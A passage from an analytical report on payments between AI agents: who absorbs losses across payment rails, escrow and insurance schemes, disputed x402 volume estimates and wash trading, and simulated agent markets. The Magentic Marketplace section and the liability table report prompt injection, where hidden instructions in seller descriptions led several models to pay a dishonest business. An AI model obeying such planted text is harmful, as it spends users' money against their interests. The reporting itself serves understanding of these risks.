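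A stablecoin payment has no built-in reversal, so the user depends on the translator to return the 5 dollars. According to the CFPB, Regulation E applies to banks and other companies that hold a consumer's account, but no such company is involved if the agent holds its own key. The user may still have a claim under contract law, but would have to find the translator's owner and pursue a case over 5 dollars. The law firm Freshfields notes that some stablecoin services may count as payment services under the new EU regulation, which could give their customers more protection.

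| What went wrong | US debit card or bank payment | US credit card | EU payment | Stablecoin from the agent's wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered Dutch instead of Danish | Probably the user | Probably the user | The user, if they authenticated the purchase; otherwise unclear | The user |
| Hidden instructions made the agent buy | Probably the user | The seller, if it did not deliver as agreed; otherwise unclear | Unclear | The user |
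| The seller delivered nothing, or something else | The user, unless a card chargeback succeeds | The seller | The seller, if a chargeback or a legal claim succeeds | The user, unless the seller refunds |

### When agents have paid other agents

Suppose the translator spends 1 dollar of its 5-dollar fee on a terminology database that returns false definitions. The translation is wrong, and the user gets the 5 dollars back through a card dispute. The translator loses its fee and can recover at most 1 dollar from the database company. If it paid in stablecoins, it may recover nothing.

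A dishonest buyer could exploit this mix of payment methods by hiring a reselling agent for 5 dollars by card and having it pay an accomplice 4.50 in stablecoins. The buyer then disputes the card charge, which leaves the reseller 4.50 short even before fees. The reseller could delay its own payments until the buyer can no longer dispute the charge. But if that takes 120 days and the reseller handles 100 such jobs a day, it would be holding 54,000 dollars that its suppliers have earned.

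Gong argues that the question in such chains is whether every economically material step stayed within the principal's mandate. Answering it requires records of every step. AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so its records may show the user's permission for the first purchase but not for later ones.

Blame may be shared. The database company supplied the false definitions, the translator failed to notice them, and the research agent chose the translator. The loss can also exceed the price of any service in the chain. If the user loses 5,000 dollars on a decision based on the report, and each seller's contract limits its liability to the price of its service, the database company owes at most 1 dollar and the translator at most 5.

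### Deposits, insurance and automated judges

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) separates the seller's fee from money that the seller handles for the buyer. Its scheme holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator has checked the seller's evidence, and also requires collateral from sellers that handle the buyer's money. Refunding the fee is enough if a translation never arrives, but not if an agent sends 5,000 dollars to the wrong supplier. Collateral could cover that loss, but it favours large sellers and depends on an evaluator who can tell good work from bad.

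Insurance would spare sellers from locking up so much money. If one translation in 100 fails, the average loss on a 5-dollar job is 5 cents. If investigating each claim costs 2 dollars, the insurer has to charge 7 cents per job to break even. On 10,000 translations it would collect 700 dollars, enough to cover the roughly 100 failures it would expect. But if all the agents used the same faulty model, every translation could fail at once, and the insurer would owe 50,000 dollars. Insurance also attracts operators who know their agents are unreliable, so insurers would need to know who runs each agent and how often it has failed.

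*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes leaving judgement to blockchain programs, because nobody can sue an agent or make it testify. A program would serve as agreement, escrow and court. The paper overlooks that a buyer can sue the person or company behind the agent if their identity is known. Its example is also an easy case, because the seller can prove cryptographically that the computation was completed.

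*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a contract for work that no program can check. The seller posts a deposit, and the contract treats the work as good unless the buyer objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or confiscates the money. Errors discovered after the deadline still hurt the seller's reputation.

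The buyer's bond can discourage honest complaints as well as false ones. Suppose the buyer gets $5 back if it wins and loses a $5 bond if it doesn't. With a judge as accurate as Qwen3.5 9B, a buyer with a bad translation would win about 74 percent of the time, so complaining is worth $2.36 on average. If the panel charges the buyer more than that, as a human expert almost certainly would, the buyer is better off accepting the loss.

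The default rule, which applies when nobody complains or decides, will settle most small cases. ERC-8183 refunds the buyer if the evaluator does not respond, so an honest seller can go unpaid. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes paying the seller if the buyer does not object, so a buyer that notices a problem late can lose its money.

For larger purchases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends contracts that name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel, though it notes that such contracts work only at human speed. That is reasonable for a $5,000 commitment. For $5 jobs, a marketplace could refund complaints without investigating them, which would cost about 5 cents per job if one in 100 buyers complained. It would then have to remove sellers who often fail and buyers who often complain, which works only if they cannot return under new names.

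## How much agents trade so far

An agent market exists when buyers pay sellers they do not control for things they want, and agents do much of the choosing. Payment records show only that money moved from one address to another, so measuring the market from them means inferring whether the buyer and seller are separate, whether the buyer wanted the purchase, and how much of the choosing an agent did. The x402 payment protocol has the best records for this because it has carried real money since May 2025 and settles on public blockchains, where anyone can count the payments.

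### Looking for agents among x402 payments

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate how much of this money comes from agents. Hodge writes for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain monitoring and would benefit if readers decided agent payments need more of it. By September 2026, known facilitators had settled about 52.7 million dollars in 198.9 million transactions on Base, Solana and Polygon, or about 26 cents each.

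Hodge removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sales by sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.62 million, a little under half of the original total.

Some of the remaining buyers are ordinary scripts, so Hodge applied two tests to identify agents. The permissive test counts a payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in the ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller. Under the permissive test, agents account for 7.5 percent of the screened money, about $1.92 million over 16 months, or $120,000 a month. Under the strict test, they account for 0.6 percent, about $154,000, or $9,600 a month. The strict monthly average falls within Hodge's own range for 2026, roughly $5,000 to $11,000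 a month.

The tests are based on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script repeats one purchase. Hodge concedes that this may miss agents with a single purpose. The research agent in the market report could also fail the tests. If it bought the query pack for 8 dollars and the translation for 5, its average payment would be too large. If it kept a separate wallet for the database and paid 0.4 cents 2,000 times, the price it paid would never vary. An agent that shuts down within the hour cannot show a pattern lasting months. A simple script that pays a model provider by the token would pass the permissive test, because its charges vary. The true share could therefore lie outside Hodge's range.

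### Why the totals disagree

Visa and Artemis, a company that sells blockchain data, counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth 15.0 million dollars in total up to 21 April 2026. They left out test payments and wash trading, in which a party pays itself or accounts it controls to make a service look busy. Visa paid for the study and has an interest in the subject because it runs a card network and contributed to MPP. On its page, Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own figures give about 14 cents. For MPP's first few weeks, it reports 115,000 transactions worth about 25,000 dollars in total, or about 22 cents each.

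A few large payments pull up the average, so the typical payment may still be tiny. Grigera Naón reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) that Chainalysis, which also sells blockchain analysis, found more than 87 percent of x402 payments on Base were under 10 cents. Payments above one dollar made up 95 percent of the value, according to an earlier Chainalysis figure in Roy's *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

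A later count by Visa and Artemis put adjusted x402 volume at 19 million dollars. According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, roughly 4,000 wallets account for about 90 percent of that spending, an average of about 4,300 dollars each.

Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis flagged an average of 64 percent of transactions as wash trading between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. Forkast puts Artemis's estimate at about half. Artemis does not publish the details of its filter because projects could use them to evade it, so outsiders cannot check what it removes.

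The starting figure affects the estimate even more than the filter does. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three totals for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million visible on blockchains, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies, so it has no obvious reason to favour the smallest figure.

The most careful count is *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), in which university researchers Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The total shrank as they applied stricter rules for what to count.

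| What the rule counts on Base | Total |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by an address that ever submitted an x402-style payment | $42.3 billion |
| Every USDC transfer that used the kind of signed authorisation x402 uses | $772 million |
| Only those submitted by known x402 facilitators | $44.1 million |
| Only those that the researchers cannot prove to be fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Only those that leave the payer's own group of linked wallets | $12.8 million |
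| Only those that also reach a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue | $187,861 |

Ling and colleagues looked for linked wallets by tracing where each wallet got its money. They call a payment fictitious if a wallet pays itself or if the payment stays within a group of wallets that sends no money out. These payments make up 21 percent of transactions and 54 percent of the value. Another 64 percent of transactions are between wallets that share a funder or a suspicious address pattern, in groups that send a little money out. The remaining 15 percent are between wallets with no such link.

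Adding their separate Solana count of 9.0 million dollars brings Ling and colleagues' total to 53.2 million, close to Hodge's 52.7 million. Both analyses discard about half the money at the first stage, although they cover different periods. They differ over how much of the rest is trade. Hodge removes sellers with few buyers, while Ling and colleagues check whether the buyers have separate owners.

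### Why anyone would fake payments

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator sent 31.6 million payments, totaling $415,765, from 337 wallets into one account. About 98 percent of that money went back to the wallet that had funded the 337 wallets, so the operator's net cost was about $6,900, or 0.02 cents per payment.

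Such payments are cheap because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that somebody could reproduce all 136.7 million settlements on Base for about $356,000 in fees, or $143,000 according to a second sampling method. People also have an incentive to make these payments, since public rankings sort x402 services by number of transactions and promoters of some crypto tokens cite that number.

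The largest facilitator began charging per settlement on 1 January 2026, and the number of payments then went through its largest sustained fall. BeInCrypto, citing Artemis, reports a drop of more than 92 percent, from about 731,000 payments a day in December to 57,000 in February. Some of the fake campaigns ended in the same days, so the fee may explain only part of the drop.

Not every group of linked wallets is a sign of cheating. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents also funds many wallets from one account, and its payments may come from real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore don't count these internal payments as evidence of independent buyers, but they don't call them fake.

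### What a blockchain record leaves out

A scheduled script and an agent that reasons about every purchase produce identical payment records. The usual signs of automated fraud are also unreliable, because genuine agents pay around the clock in small, regular amounts too. Ling and colleagues did find that buyers of services in Coinbase's catalogue paid mostly at certain hours of the day, while wallets making fictitious payments paid at an almost constant rate. The buyers more likely to be real customers seem to follow a person's working day, but that person may be running either an agent or a script.

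Dune's *Agentic Payments* describes a dataset that labels every x402 settlement as agentic and as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. An analyst who relies on these labels will count the three wallets' payments to themselves as real trade.

Not knowing who controls each address distorts the figures in both directions. If Hodge counted buyers by address, one operator with ten wallets could pass the ten-buyer screen, while a wallet company with a thousand real customers could look like a single owner in Ling and colleagues' analysis. The balance between buyers and sellers is also unclear. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 16,892 paying and 84,314 receiving addresses on Base in the 30 days before 3 August 2026, or about five receiving addresses for every paying one. Ling and colleagues, over a longer period on the same blockchain, found about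 four paying addresses for every receiving one.

If wallets were verifiably linked to their owners, analysts could count owners instead of addresses. But the ERC-8004 registry lets owners make unverified claims, and Hodge reports that most participants make none. Verifying the owner would still not show whether software chose the purchase. To show that, the seller or the wallet provider would have to publish part of the agent's log or mandate.

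Chainalysis interprets its data more hopefully. In late 2025, the median new wallet held its money for 73 days before paying anyone. In the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding ongoing tasks. It could be, but people who make fake payments also fund wallets and use them immediately, and the article doesn't mention filtering out wash trading.

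The transaction count also depends on how agents pay. Buying 2,000 queries one by one through x402 produces 2,000 settlements, buying them as a pack produces one, and using a payment channel may produce two. Dune counts MPP sessions only when money moves on the blockchain, and it leaves out MPP's card payments. If agents switch from single payments to channels, the number of transactions could fall sharply while trade grows, so dollars paid to independent sellers are a better measure of trade.

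None of these totals include card purchases. Visa distinguishes small payments between programs from purchases that agents make for people, such as flights, which are mostly paid for by card. Its page gives totals for x402 and MPP but none for cards, although Visa has announced live card purchases by agents. Card purchases could easily add up to more than the 15.0 million dollars that Visa and Artemis counted on x402, which equals 150,000 purchases of the 100-dollar shoes in an earlier example.

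### Markets where identity and payment already work

Experiments can separate the effect of identity and payment from other factors by providing both. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each agent registered with the market and received a token that identified it, and the market handled the payments. The agents could search, send messages, propose orders, pay and read replies.

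A customer might ask for a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the customer paid the average price of 10 dollars, they gained 10 dollars when the order met every requirement and lost 10 dollars when the restaurant had no outdoor seating. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and losses and repeated each experiment five times.

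When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Giving agents 100 search results instead of three lowered the customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first, so a business in such a market would gain more from faster servers than from lower prices. In a test with three identical businesses, agents took the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, although the advantage was 4.5-fold in the least biased case.

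Some businesses planted false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tactics, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Invented awards also fooled the small models. Better credentials would have helped against this, because the market verified each business's identity but not its awards. The other failures came from the agents' search and judgement. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

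Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, ran a market with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Each of 69 employees received a 100-dollar budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated for a week in the company's chat system without asking for approval, and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. The employees exchanged the goods in person, and Anthropic settled the balances by gift card.

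The week's trade among 69 colleagues exceeded the roughly 1,200 to 2,500 dollars that Hodge attributes to all agents on x402 in a typical week. The comparison favors the office market because Anthropic supplied the money and the participants had volunteered to trade. Still, people were willing to let agents spend for them when they knew whom they were trading with and somebody guaranteed payment.

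Agents running a stronger model got better prices. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and, in two of the runs, randomly gave some people its smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which an identity check would not have prevented.

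### Why so little trade

Missing identity is a weak explanation for the low volume on x402. Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites in Coinbase's catalogue that offered payment on Base, and 474 answered with a price. Those sellers were advertising to any program that could pay. Yet among the catalogue's receiving addresses that had ever been active, the median had earned only $3.96 in total. The release of x402's second version in December 2025, which added reusable sessions, had no visible effect on the number of payments either. This is weaker evidence because fake payments dominated the count and developers need months to adopt a new version.

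Sellers' identity may matter more than buyers', because a buyer that cannot tell good services from bad has reason not to buy. Identity also matters for purchases that x402 hardly covers, such as credit purchases and expensive services, so low x402 volume is weak evidence about them.

Approval steps are another possible explanation for why agents trade so little. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* values a person's time at 25 dollars an hour and estimates that confirming one payment costs 3 to 10 cents. That adds between a fifth and three quarters to the price of Visa's average payment of 14 cents. But an x402 buyer can put money into a wallet and let the agent spend it without further approval, so confirmations do not explain why agents with funded wallets spend so little, though they may explain why few people fund one. Approval steps are a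 stronger explanation for card and bank payments, where EU law can require the user's approval and some banks refuse agents altogether.

Agents also have few sellers to buy from. The catalogue's 25,163 entries for Base lead to only 811 receiving addresses, and two of those addresses account for 77 percent of the entries. Only 249 of the 811 had earned at least 10 dollars. Jin and colleagues report 639,049 dollars paid in 30 days, which is 7.58 dollars per receiving address, before any filter for wash trading. The shortage of sellers is partly a result of low demand, since there is little reason to maintain a service that earns 4 dollars.

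Poor judgement probably discourages larger purchases more than small ones, because booking the wrong flight costs a user hundreds of dollars, while an agent that wastes a cent on a bad seller can try another. Poor judgement also did not stop agents from trading in the experiments, where they bought readily and sometimes made bad purchases.

The explanation that best fits the x402 evidence is that agents seldom need to pay strangers. Their users already have accounts with model providers and data companies, and payments through those accounts never appear in x402 totals. For the market report, 12 of the 17 dollars could go through such accounts, leaving only the translation to buy from a stranger. Hodge's breakdown of what people bought also suggests little early demand for services. In late 2025, much of the spending was consistent with buying newly created meme tokens, and there was also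 a burst of payments to one AI service.

A marketplace could test the explanations by giving a random half of its agents verified credentials and comparing what the two halves buy from sellers they have never used. If identity is the obstacle, the agents with credentials should buy more from new sellers, and sellers should offer them credit or better terms. If both halves keep buying from the same few suppliers, the obstacle is probably that nothing new is worth buying.
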